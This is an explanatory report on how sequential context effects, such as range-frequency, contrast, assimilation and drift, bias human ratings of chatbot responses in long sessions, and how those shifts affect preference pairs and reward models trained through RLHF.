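# Sequential context effects when participants rate many AI responses in one session

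## How ratings given in one session become preference data

Sequential context effects are changes in a person's rating of one item caused by the other items in the same sitting. Psychologists first studied them with simple stimuli such as weights and tones, and researchers have since studied them in text annotation, machine translation and synthetic speech. The same problem arises when AI developers ask people to rate dozens of chatbot responses in a row and then treat each score as a judgment of one response alone.

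In this report, a session is one unbroken run of ratings by one participant. The context of a rating is the other responses, already seen or still expected, that the participant judges the current one against. A score shift is the part of a rating that comes from the session rather than the response itself.

Developers use these ratings to compare chatbots and to train them. The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge responses, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A shift in people's ratings can therefore affect how the finished chatbot responds.

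### From scores to pairs

In the simplest sessions, a participant reads a prompt and one response, rates the response on a scale such as 1 to 5, and moves on to the next. Other designs show several responses at once. For *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), four computer science students saw six responses to each instruction and gave each response a quality score from 1 to 5. The annotators of HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, saw two responses to a prompt and scored both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities.

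Many reward models learn from preference pairs instead of scores. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. To convert scores into pairs, developers mark the higher-scoring response as better and usually drop ties. Four scored responses to one prompt yield up to six pairs, and fifteen yield up to 105. Some researchers also keep the size of the gap between scores. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), an analysis of disagreement between annotators, a gap of one point in HelpSteer2 counts as a slight preference and a gap of two or more points as a significant one.

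The reward model then learns from the pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a reward *r*, a single number, and sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training minimizes a loss, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, write as

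$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>c</sub> the chosen response, *y*<sub>r</sub> the rejected one and *θ* the adjustable parameters of the model. The loss is small when the chosen response already has the higher reward and large when it has the lower one.

A reversed pair, which records the worse response as the winner, can affect a reward model more than a correct pair does. Suppose the model correctly scores response A one unit above response B. The loss has a slope of 0.27 in size for a pair with A as the winner, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a pair with B as the winner, which narrows it. At that gap, it takes about three correct pairs to offset one reversed pair.

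### Shifts that cancel and shifts that do not

Only the difference between two scores decides a pair, so what matters about a score shift is whether it falls equally on both responses. Write each score as the participant's judgment of the response by itself, *v*, plus a shift *b* common to the whole session and a shift *p* that depends on position. When both responses come from one session, the difference is

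$$s_A - s_B = (v_A - v_B) + (p_A - p_B)$$

The common shift *b* has vanished and the positional shifts remain. Take a scale from 1 to 100 on which a participant, free of any context, would give A 62 points and B 55:

| Situation | Score of A | Score of B | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 62 | 55 | A wins by 7 |
| Severe participant takes 10 points off everything | 52 | 45 | A wins by 7 |
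| A follows an excellent response (−9), B follows a poor one (+3) | 53 | 58 | B wins by 5 |
| A falls in a severe session (−10), B in a neutral one | 52 | 55 | B wins by 3 |

The last row shows why both ratings must come from the same session. Severity is harmless within a session, but it can reverse the preference when a pair combines ratings from two different sessions.

Even within one session, a shift that raises or lowers two judgments equally cancels out exactly only if the scale is fine and the ratings are away from its ends. On a five-point scale, judgments of 4.4 and 3.4 are recorded as 4 and 3, so the first response is preferred. A lenient participant who adds 1.2 to both reaches 5.6 and 4.6, which are both recorded as 5. The pair is then a tie and is left out of the training data.

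A participant's scores can also move closer together during a session without changing their average. If the spread halves, the same response still wins each pair, but a two-point gap becomes a one-point gap, and a significant preference becomes a slight one. This matters when training uses preference strength. Wang and colleagues took preference strengths from direct comparisons and multiplied each pair's loss by its strength. Their reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 91.5 using the unweighted loss.

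Regression reward models learn to predict individual scores instead of comparing pairs. No score is subtracted from another, so a shift common to a whole session stays in the training target. Averaging over several participants reduces the shift but removes it only if severe and lenient sessions happen to balance. Regression models also perform well. In the same experiments, one that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0, and the best model, at 94.1, began as a regression model and continued with Bradley-Terry training.

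### How existing collections arrange a session

Whether rating shifts cancel in practice depends on who rated each response, which responses appeared next to it, and the order in which they were rated. Public datasets differ considerably in how much of this information they preserve.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) is a large collection of scalar ratings. The researchers asked participants to write their own prompts and hold six conversations with chatbots. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants, because the researchers wanted to avoid anchoring and to keep scores in one conversation from depending on scores in another. They collected 68,371 scores from 1,396 people,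 about 49 each. The whole task, including an opening survey, took 70 minutes on average, though some people spread it over several sittings.

PRISM shows the four answers to an opening prompt on one screen, so a participant's overall severity cancels when any two of those answers are compared. The effect of screen position does not cancel, and nobody can check it from the public files because the identifier that distinguishes answers within a turn is random and unrelated to how the interface displayed them. The files do include turn numbers and the time each conversation ended, so an analyst can put a participant's conversations in order. The model that scored highest in the first turn supplied both answers in every later turn of that conversation. Participants therefore partly chose, through their early scores, the context in which they gave the later ones.

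*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a more recent study of how similar different language models' outputs are, used responses fixed in advance. The researchers took 15 responses to each of 50 prompts and gathered 25 ratings of each response on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. Workers on Prolific, a recruitment platform, rated 15 items per session, which works out to 1,250 sessions, and could sign up for more than one. Two sessions taken in a row would count as one longer session in the sense used here. The annotation appendix does not specify how the researchers ordered the 15 items, whether responses to the same prompt appeared in the same session, or whether the released data preserve the order.

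This omission affects how much readers can trust the averages. With 25 ratings per response, one participant's odd score has little effect on the average. Averaging would also remove most positional shifts if participants saw the items in different random orders, but not if they all saw the same order, because all 25 ratings of a response would then have the same shift.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave each of 33 graduate students 40 prompts with two responses per prompt. The students scored all 80 responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared them in pairs. The researchers reshuffled the items between the two tasks.

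Order may affect ratings even when there are only two responses. In HelpSteer2, the second response received the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses or that annotators favoured whatever they read last, but their data cannot separate the two explanations. Dsouza and Kovatchev found the opposite pattern, with students preferring the first response in 43% of comparisons and the second in 37%. Their design has an advantage over that of HelpSteer2 because the students also rated every response on its own. The responses listed first did better in those ratings too, receiving the top score in 23% of cases against 16% for those listed second. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the preference for the first response comes from the quality of the responses.

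Some recent studies that use direct comparisons report more about the sequence of items. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested how people judge advertising in chatbot responses, the software shuffled the tasks for each participant and never placed the same advertised entity in two consecutive questions. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators each judged 12 items, including two calibration items shared by all six to link their judgments.

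Order was not an experimental condition in PRISM, *Artificial Hivemind*, or the student ratings, so none of them can show how much it affected the scores. In *Position*, a critique of the assumption that ratings express real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that the most widely used feedback datasets lack the repeated items and time records needed to test a rater's stability.

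PRISM is a partial exception, because a few participants rated the same exchange more than once. One of them scored an identical reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 identical repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and they attribute 25 to participants who had no real opinion. But a shift caused by the rest of the session would produce the same kind of gap, and they classified the cases by the content of the exchange, not by what the participant had seen before it. Because they selected only repeats with large gaps, their sample is also weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

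### When scores and direct comparisons disagree

A pair derived from two scores often doesn't match the choice people make when they see both responses side by side, because scores carry shifts or noise. In an early measurement, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023, *Peering Through Preferences*) had one group of crowd workers score responses from 1 to 7 and another group compare the same responses in pairs. The two methods agreed in only 40.6% of 500 cases.

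That figure overstates the conflict between the two methods. In about 45% of cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which is expected because whole-number scores often coincide. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of cases. The groups also consisted of different people, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people.

An appendix to the same study offers more direct evidence of a context effect. Bansal and colleagues collected another set of scores on the same seven-point scale, but with both responses to a prompt rated together. The preferences derived from these scores conflicted with those derived from single ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, about as often as direct choices did. Without a count of the ties, or a repeat of the single ratings to measure noise, this result only suggests a context effect.

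Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students both score responses and choose between them directly, so differences between people could not explain disagreements between the two methods. A student's scores and direct choice gave the same result in 60% of cases and opposite winners in 12%. Changing the method therefore changed the result about as often as changing the student, since two different students who both compared the responses directly gave the same result in 59% of cases.

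Part of the disagreement between two rating formats would occur without any change of method. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their own direct comparisons after three days, with the earlier choices hidden, they favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The sample is small, but this result makes a 40% disagreement rate between formats much less concerning.

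Scores and direct preferences agree far more closely when people give both on one screen. In HelpSteer2, the difference in helpfulness scores between two responses had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the direct preference. But annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, and Wang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry models from early experiments with score-derived pairs as "comparatively lackluster". The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), consists of direct comparisons. Coarse scales, noise and score shifts could all contribute to these mismatches, but none of the studies measures how much each contributes.

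### Four explanations of the shifts

Four explanations compete to account for score shifts, and each makes a prediction that the others do not.

- Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed, holds that a rating averages an item's place in the range of the context and its rank there. A change in the overall mix should move a score even if the preceding response and the position in the session stay the same.
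- A contrast effect moves a rating away from the value of earlier items, and an assimilation effect moves it towards their value or towards the scores they received. In the version that concerns successive responses, swapping only the response just before should be enough to move the next score, and the effect should fade within a few items.
- Anchoring on early items is the use of the first few responses to fix what the points of the scale mean. Swapping those first few should move scores through the rest of the session, long after the responses themselves have passed.
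- Drift is a gradual change in a participant's severity, spread of scores or consistency, and fatigue, a loss of care or effort with time, is one possible cause of it. A hidden repeat, which is a response shown twice without notice, should receive a different or less reliable score late in the session even when the mix, the preceding response and the opening are all held constant.

The explanations also imply different distortions in preference pairs. A stable mix of responses can widen or narrow the gap between two ratings but cannot reverse their order, because the better response keeps both the higher place in the range and the higher rank. Anchoring on the opening responses largely cancels out when both responses in a pair come later, but less so when one of them is part of the opening. Drift in severity has little effect on pairs rated close together and more on pairs rated far apart.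 Contrast and assimilation can distort a pair wherever its responses fall in the session, because two responses in a sequence always have different predecessors.

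## Range-frequency theory and the mix of responses in a session

Two participants can agree on how good a response is and still score it differently, because one read it among weak responses and the other among strong ones. Range-frequency theory predicts how far apart their scores will be. Most of the evidence for it comes from items simpler than text. In *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, Parducci reports the same pattern in ratings of lifted weights, dot patterns, the size of squares, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of facial expressions. None of these is much like a chatbot response, but one formula has fit the ratings of all of them, which is the best reason to expect it to work for responses too.

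### How the theory turns quality into a rating

Range-frequency theory assumes that people follow two rules at once. They divide the range from the worst item to the best into equal parts, one for each point of the scale, and they try to use every point equally often. When the items are unevenly spread, the rules conflict, and the rating falls between the ratings that each rule would give.

The first rule gives each item a range value, which is its place between the two extremes of the context:

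$$R = \frac{s - \min}{\max - \min}$$

Here *s* is the quality that the participant perceives in the item, and min and max are the lowest and highest qualities in the context. The second rule gives the item a frequency value, which is its place in the ranking of all *N* items, counted from the worst:

$$F = \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{N - 1}$$

Both values run from 0 to 1. The judgment is their weighted average:

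$$J = wR + (1 - w)F$$

Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) note in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* that studies typically find about equal weights, which puts *w* near 0.5. Their formula attaches *w* to the frequency value instead, but this makes no difference at 0.5. On a seven-point scale, the predicted rating is 1 + 6*J*.

Suppose one response in a session has a quality of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Its rating depends on the rest of the session as follows:

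| Qualities in the session | *R* | *F* | *J* | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, **50**, 90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| 10, **50**, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| 30, 40, **50**, 90 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 4.0 |

The first two sessions have the same worst and best responses, so the range value stays at 0.50. The rating differs by 1.8 points because four responses are worse than this one in the first session and only one is worse in the second. The third session is the same as the first but with the two weakest responses removed. The rating falls by 0.9 because the response is now closer to the bottom of the range and outranks fewer others. A developer could therefore lower a chatbot's rating by dropping two weak chatbots from a comparison, without changing the chatbot itself.

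The mix can reverse the order of two responses rated in different sessions, but not of two rated in the same session. For example, a response of quality 60 gets a rating of 4.1 in the second session, while the response of quality 50 gets 4.9 in the first.

The mix of responses also changes the size of the gaps between ratings. In the first session, ratings rise by about one point from quality 40 to 50 and by 2.1 points from 50 to 90, or about half a point for every ten units of quality. Ratings spread out where many responses are close in quality, so a training method that treats the gap between two scores as preference strength will learn partly from this crowding as well as from raters' preferences.

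A session's average rating turns out to say little about how good its responses were. The frequency values always average 0.5, so only the range values can move the average:

$$\bar{J} = 0.5 + w\,\frac{\bar{s} - m}{\max - \min}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average quality and *m* is the midpoint between the worst and best items. If every response in a session improves by 20 units, the average quality and the midpoint rise together and the average rating does not change. It rises only when the distribution has a negative skew, meaning that most items lie near the top of the range and a few lie far below.

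Parducci tested this prediction with small amounts of money. On each trial, participants turned over a card, won the sum on it and rated how satisfying the win was. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, with the larger sums coming up more often. The other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly the smaller sums. Both groups won 14 cents on average. With range and frequency weighted equally, the theory predicts average ratings of 4.5 for the first group and 3.5 for the second on the seven-point scale. The actual averages were 4.5 and 3.4.

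He then calculated what would happen if the experimenter raised half of the first group's 21-cent wins to 30 cents. These participants would win more money, but their predicted average rating would fall from 4.5 to 4.0 because every other win would look smaller next to the new maximum. The same arithmetic applies when a session gains one outstanding response. In the table's first session, the response of quality 50 would get the full 7 points if the response of quality 90 were absent.

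### Why the theory displaced adaptation-level theory

The main earlier account was adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson proposed in 1947. He argued that people judge an item against a single reference point, the adaptation level, which is a weighted average of everything of that kind they have encountered, both during the experiment and before it. They give the middle rating to an item that matches this level and rate other items by how far above or below it they lie.

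Birnbaum and Rouvere recount a 1963 study that asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about ten said 36, college students said 41 and people in their seventies said 49. The theory could account for these answers with a weighted average of the respondents' own ages and the ages in the experiment.

An average does not capture the shape of a distribution. Parducci's two groups won the same amount on average, so if a cent counts the same throughout the range, Helson's theory predicts the same adaptation level and the same average rating for both. Their actual average ratings differed by a full point.

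In a stricter test in 1974, Michael Birnbaum asked people to judge the magnitude of numerals in nine distributions, some of which packed extra numerals into alternate stretches of the range. Under range-frequency theory, ratings climb fastest where items crowd together, because each additional item below raises an item's rank. If two distributions crowd different stretches, their rating curves can cross twice. Under adaptation-level theory, the ratings in one context must be a linear function of the ratings in the other, so the curves can cross at most once. Range-frequency theory described the numeral ratings well.

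Birnbaum also used the theory to estimate, from the ratings, how large each numeral seemed to people once the effect of the distribution was removed. His estimates agreed with those from a separate experiment in which people judged differences and ratios between numerals. This agreement supports the theory more strongly than a good fit alone, since a formula that was only flexible enough to fit one set of ratings would not be expected to match results from a different task.

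Birnbaum and Rouvere later applied the double-crossing design to salaries. Their participants imagined a list of what 22 equally qualified people earned for the same job, and rated from 1 to 7 how happy they would be with each salary. Both versions of the list ran from $40,000 to $52,000 and shared seven salaries, but the other salaries were concentrated in different parts of that range. A salary of $46,000 was ninth from the bottom in one version and fourteenth in the other. With equal weights, range-frequency theory predicts ratings of 3.6 and 4.4. The second list had a slightly higher average, so adaptation-level theory predicts the same or a lower rating there. Participants rated $46,000 significantly higher in the second list, and the two curves crossed near $44,000 and $48,000, as range-frequency theory predicts.

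After this result, the only remaining rival to range-frequency theory is decision by sampling, a newer theory in which people compare an item with a sample from memory and only its rank in the sample counts. To test it, Birnbaum and Rouvere ran a second experiment in which 13 salaries kept the same ranks in four lists while the lowest and highest salaries changed. If only rank mattered, the ratings of those 13 would have stayed the same. They shifted with both endpoints and rose most steeply in the list with the narrowest range. Of the six theories compared, only range-frequency theory accounts for both experiments.

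Its simplest version still exaggerates the effect. For the first experiment, it predicts average ratings from 1 to 7, but the observed averages ranged from 1.6 to 5.6. In the second, the gaps between the lists were smaller than predicted. Applying the formula to a rating session, with the session as the only context, would probably overestimate the shift.

### Finer scales and more distinct items

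Developers may be able to reduce the effect of the mix by using a finer scale. In 1982, Parducci found that the effect weakened as he added points to the scale, and that it was small on a 100-point scale with five different stimuli. But the effect also grew with the number of distinct stimuli. He and Douglas Wedell returned to this pattern, called the category effect, in a 1986 paper.

Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, show how much the number of distinct stimuli matters. They gave each participant a sheet with 11 dot patterns to rate from very light to very dark. Six patterns, with 12 to 90 dots, appeared on every sheet. The other five were mostly light on one version and mostly dark on the other. The pattern with 27 dots ranked eighth from the lightest on the first version and third on the second, though both versions had the same extremes. Equal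 weights on the range and frequency principles imply that its ratings on the two versions would differ by a quarter of the scale, which is one point on a five-point scale or about 25 points on a 100-point scale.

The ratings followed the general shape that the theory predicts on both the 5-point and 100-point scales, and the effect was still large on the 100-point scale. A similar effect appeared when participants had no fixed scale and could use any number to express how dark each pattern was compared with a standard.

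Chatbot sessions resemble the 11-pattern sheets more than the five-stimulus experiment, because nearly every response a participant reads is different. The 100-point slider in PRISM therefore protects less against the effect of the mix of responses than one would expect from such a fine scale. The mix should matter more in the sessions behind *Artificial Hivemind*, which combine a coarse five-point scale with 15 distinct items. These conclusions are inferred from ratings of dots, though, and responses differ in many more ways than darkness.

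### The same voices in better company

Researchers who test synthetic speech call this problem range-equalizing bias, because listeners tend to use the whole scale regardless of the clips' quality. Their standard measure, the mean opinion score, averages the ratings that listeners give to clips one at a time, usually from 1 to 5. Their tests are therefore closer to chatbot sessions than a sheet of dots or a list of salaries is.

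Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from an existing test in which 304 listeners had rated clips from 187 systems, a count that includes some recordings of natural speech. They ranked the systems by their original scores and ran new tests with only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11. Each time they halved the number of systems, they doubled the number of clips from each one, so each listener rated about 180 clips regardless of the test. The 200 new listeners were native English speakers, and each took part only once.

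In the original test, no clip from the top 11 systems received a rating of 1. When new listeners heard only those 11, they gave many ratings of 1. The worst-ranked of the 11, a system from a 2011 competition, scored 1.28 points lower than in the original test, the largest drop in any of the tests. The largest gain was 0.15 points.

The narrower tests also revealed differences that the wide test had hidden. The table counts the pairs of systems whose ratings differed significantly:

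| Systems compared | Significant pairs in the original test | Significant pairs when tested alone | Ratings per system when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 93 | 2,400 | 1,823 | 128 |
| Top 46 | 354 | 562 | 256 |
| Top 23 | 61 | 152 | 384 |
| Top 11 | 2 | 25 | 384 |

The original test had 304 ratings per system, so the number of significant pairs partly reflects how many ratings each test had. Having fewer ratings probably explains the fall in the first row, and having more may have helped in the last two. The test of the top 46 is the most convincing, because it produced more significant pairs with fewer ratings. Range-frequency theory predicts this gain, because removing the bad systems narrows the range and the same difference in quality then covers more of the scale.

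The drop of 1.28 points is less certain. Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the full test with the new listeners, so the drop includes any general difference in severity between the old and new groups. They also chose systems with high original scores, some of which were high by luck and would have fallen in any second test. They suspect that the original ranking of this system was unreliable.

The drops also did not grow steadily as the tests narrowed. The largest was 1.05 points with 93 systems, 1.11 with 46, 0.89 with 23 and 1.28 with 11. If listeners had simply spread the full scale across whatever they heard, the worst system should have lost more in each smaller test, since it started from a higher original score. Listeners probably did not judge by the session alone. Cooper and Yamagishi reach the same conclusion because listeners chose high scores more often than low ones even in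 the narrowest tests, as though they still remembered how bad synthetic speech can be.

The skew alone is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. Five of the top 11 "systems" were natural speech, so much of the material probably lay near the top of its own range. Range-frequency theory predicts a high average for such a mix even if listeners had no outside standard.

Cooper and Yamagishi cite a re-evaluation in which listeners rated three systems from a 2013 speech competition alongside four modern neural systems. The old systems lost a full point and kept their order, but a difference between two of them was no longer significant. Published scores for Tacotron 2, a speech system from 2018, have similarly fallen from 4.53 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these three tests differed in nearly everything, including training data and listeners, but the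 theory would predict such a decline as competing systems improve. An unchanged chatbot could lose points in the same way if participants rated it next to newer ones each year.

### Whether the impression changes or only the number

A participant who reads a decent response among excellent ones may think less of it, or may think the same of it but pick a lower number. If only the number changes, preference data from direct comparisons of two responses should be free of the effect, and an analyst could in principle recover the original impression from the ratings. If the impression changes, the direct comparisons may be wrong too.

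Parducci treats *J* as the person's internal judgment and the rating as a simple conversion of it into points on the scale. Mellers and Birnbaum instead allow the mix of responses to affect the later step, in which the person turns an impression into a number. Ratings of single items cannot distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same numbers.

To separate them, Mellers and Birnbaum asked other participants to judge the difference in darkness between two dot patterns, with the same light and dark mixes as before. If crowding had changed how dark the patterns looked, pairs in the crowded part of the range should have seemed further apart. But the order of the judged differences did not depend on the mix. So for dots, at least, the mix changed how people used the scale without changing how dark the patterns looked to them.

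Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, found the same with a task closer to grading. They asked 160 students to rate the performance of hypothetical classmates from 1 to 9, most of them from two exam scores. In one class most students had low totals, and in the other most had high totals. Forty of the hypothetical classmates appeared in both classes and received higher ratings in the low-scoring class.

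The mix also altered how the two exams seemed to combine. A high score on one exam made the other seem to matter less in the weak class and more in the strong class. Mellers and Birnbaum estimated the impressions behind the ratings and found them almost identical in the two classes and close to a plain sum of the two scores. Only the conversion of impressions into ratings had changed, and it followed range-frequency theory. Someone looking only at the ratings could wrongly conclude that people weigh exam results by different rules in different classes. Researchers who study how accuracy and tone combine in ratings of chatbot responses could likewise mistake an effect of the mix of responses in their sessions for a rule of preference.

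In a third experiment with the dot patterns, participants compared the darkness of a pattern with the size of a circle, and this time the mix did change the values behind their judgments. Mellers and Birnbaum suggest that people who compare unlike things first judge each one's position among others of its kind and then compare the two positions.

Two answers to the same factual question are probably similar enough for the first result to apply, so the session's mix should do little harm to a direct choice between them. Comparing a poem with a piece of code may be more like the case of the dots and circles. The analogy with dots and exam scores is also limited, because their values are plain to see, while people have to work out the quality of a chatbot response. An earlier response may teach them what a good answer should contain. A participant who has just read a thorough answer may notice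 an omission they would otherwise have missed, in which case their impression itself has changed for good reason.

### What participants compare a response with

The formulas are undefined for the first response in a session. With only one item, its rank minus one, *N* − 1, and the range are all 0, so the formulas divide 0 by 0. The participant still gives a rating, so some of the context must come from elsewhere.

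Someone who rates chatbot responses one at a time has to use the scale before knowing how good or bad the rest will be. The classic experiments largely avoided this problem by showing people the context in advance. Participants in Birnbaum and Rouvere's salary experiments read the whole list before rating anything, the exam raters practised on 15 representative cases, and the dot patterns were all on one sheet. Parducci found similar context effects whether people saw the items together or in succession, which suggests that the theory works for sequences once people have seen enough of the items. The theory does not specify how many are enough.

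A participant forty responses into a session may remember only the last few, which would then set the range and the ranks. In that case, the effect of the mix would be hard to distinguish from a contrast effect of the immediately preceding response.

Ratings also depend on what participants experienced before the experiment, which Birnbaum and Rouvere, using Helson's term, call residual context. In the salary study, it sometimes outweighed the effect of the listed salaries. Of the 325 people in the first experiment, 34 rated every salary 1 and 14 rated every salary 7. Some who gave all 1s commented that nobody could live on so little, while some who gave all 7s found the same salaries unbelievably high.

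Among participants who worked full time, those with higher incomes also rated the listed salaries lower. Birnbaum and Rouvere used the theory to estimate the range of salaries each income group had in mind. People who earned less than $40,000 rated as if salaries ran from about $27,000 to $58,000, and people who earned $85,000 or more as if they ran from about $39,000 to $69,000. These estimates depend on an assumed shape for the distribution, and income groups differ in other ways too. But they help explain why the ratings in the experiment never covered the whole scale. If participants reserve the ends of the scale for salaries outside the list, the mix of salaries in the list can have only a limited effect on their ratings.

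People who rate chatbot responses probably differ in the same way. Someone who uses a leading chatbot every day has seen many excellent answers and may reserve the top score for them, while someone new to chatbots has little to compare a response with except the others in the session. The same mix of responses would then shift the newcomer's scores more. Giving both raters the same practice set could make their contexts more alike, but the experienced user would still have prior knowledge that the newcomer lacks.

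Past experience can also supply a different context for each item. Birnbaum asked one group to rate how big the number 9 is and another group to rate 221, and 9 was rated as bigger. Presumably people compared 9 with other single digits and 221 with other three-digit numbers. People who rated both numbers did not make this mistake. Similarly, if one group rates only a small chatbot and another group rates only a leading one, each group may judge by what it expects of that kind of system, and the small chatbot could receive the higher average rating.

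## Contrast and assimilation between successive responses

If participants remember only the last few responses, those few should affect the next rating more than anything they read half an hour earlier. Range-frequency theory instead predicts the same rating whether an excellent response came immediately before the current one or thirty responses earlier. Experiments with tones, faces and text suggest that the last item or two affect ratings beyond the effect of the overall mix of items.

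After an excellent response, an average one may get a lower score than usual (contrast) or a higher one (assimilation). Researchers have found both effects, sometimes in the same set of ratings. One reason both occur is that the previous item's quality and the score the participant gave it can each affect the next rating.

### The pull of the previous score and the push of the previous item

Psychophysicists, who study how physical stimuli relate to perception, found these effects early on in judgments of loudness. In 1968, Holland and Lockhead reported that judgments of a tone shifted towards the tone just before it but away from the tones two to five places back. In 1977, Jesteadt, Luce and Green proposed a regression that separates the effect of the previous score from that of the previous item:

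$$R_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Q_t + \beta_2 R_{t-1} + \beta_3 Q_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $R_t$ and $Q_t$ are the rating and quality of the current item, $R_{t-1}$ and $Q_{t-1}$ are those of the previous item, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random error. A positive $\beta_2$ means that the current rating shifts towards the previous rating, and a negative $\beta_3$ means that it shifts away from the previous item's quality. For faces or text, where nobody can measure quality directly, researchers usually use the item's average rating from many people.

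Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, applied this regression to faces. They analyzed the ratings of 25 female students, who each rated the attractiveness of 80 men's faces twice, in random order, on a scale from 1 to 8. When the previous rating was one point higher, the next rating was 0.21 points higher on average. When the previous face was one point more attractive, as measured by a separate group's average rating, the next rating was 0.23 points lower. Ratings of ringtones showed a similar pattern, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it in judgments of sweetness and chair prices.

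The two effects can occur together because a participant's rating of a face often differs from the face's usual rating. If a participant rates a face one point higher than other people do, only assimilation changes, and the next rating rises by 0.21. If the previous face is one point more attractive, participants rate it about 1.09 points higher, and assimilation raises the next rating by 0.23. But contrast with the more attractive face lowers the next rating by the same amount, so the effects cancel. An experimenter who replaced only the previous face could therefore find no average change in the next rating, even with both effects present.

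### How drift can look like a sequence effect

This near-perfect cancellation has another possible explanation. Suppose the previous face has no effect at all, but each participant's severity wanders, so that a lenient spell lasts for several faces. If a participant has just rated a face higher than its usual rating, they are probably in a lenient spell, and their next rating will probably be high too. If a share *ρ* of the excess carries over from one rating to the next, then

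$$R_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Q_t + \rho\,(R_{t-1} - \beta_1 Q_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives a coefficient of *ρ* for the previous rating and −*ρβ*<sub>1</sub> for the previous face. With *ρ* at 0.21 and *β*<sub>1</sub> at 1.09, slow changes in severity would by themselves produce a coefficient of −0.23 for the previous face, which is what Huang and colleagues found. Their first experiment therefore cannot distinguish such changes from real assimilation to the previous rating and contrast with the previous face.

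A 2015 experiment by Pegors and colleagues, described by Huang and colleagues, provides better evidence of contrast. Participants alternated between rating one face for attractiveness and the next for hair darkness. An attractive face lowered the attractiveness rating of the following face, even though participants had rated only the first face's hair. Drift in how severely participants rated cannot explain this, because they gave the first face no attractiveness rating that a lenient period could have raised.

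The best test of whether ratings are pulled toward the previous rating comes from Huang and colleagues, who alternated faces with ringtones. A higher rating for a ringtone predicted a higher rating for the next face (coefficient 0.07), and a higher rating for a face predicted a higher rating for the next ringtone (0.06). The quality of the previous item had no effect when it was of the other kind. This result supports a real pull from the previous rating, although a general change in how severely participants rated would also have produced both coefficients. The effect is small and only just reached statistical significance.

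Another way to avoid the problem is to leave out the previous score and use only the previous item's quality, which is unrelated to the participant's severity when the order is random. This gives the net effect of the previous item. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, take this approach in a statistical model for assessments such as clinical examinations. The model estimates the carry-over separately for each rater, so one rater can show contrast and another assimilation.

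Many studies correlate each score with the one before, which is less reliable than either regression. Suppose a severe participant gives scores of 2, 3, 2, 3 and a lenient one gives 4, 5, 4, 5. Within each session, higher and lower scores alternate, so the correlation is −1. But if an analyst pools the two sessions, the correlation is +0.64, because all the severe participant's scores are lower than the lenient participant's. The analyst would report assimilation even though both participants showed contrast.

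Drift causes the same problem within a single session. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, analyzed 3,872 scores from eight Olympic finals. When he pooled all the rounds, neighbouring scores correlated positively in every event, from 0.04 to 0.29. But divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and make more mistakes, so scores fall over the event. Within rounds, the correlation was between −0.19 and −0.36 in six events and about zero in the other two. Kramer concludes that judges show a contrast effect.

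But splitting the scores into short rounds creates its own bias. In a set of *n* scores, the scores around a high one are on average below the mean, because the high one raises that mean. Neighbours therefore have an expected correlation of about −1/(*n* − 1) even if judges ignore the order. For a round of eight dives this is −0.14, which is a large part of the contrast Kramer found. The divers also kept the same order in every round, so if strong and weak pairs happened to alternate, they did so throughout the event. The same bias would be about −0.07 in a session of 15 responses and −0.01 in a session of 100.

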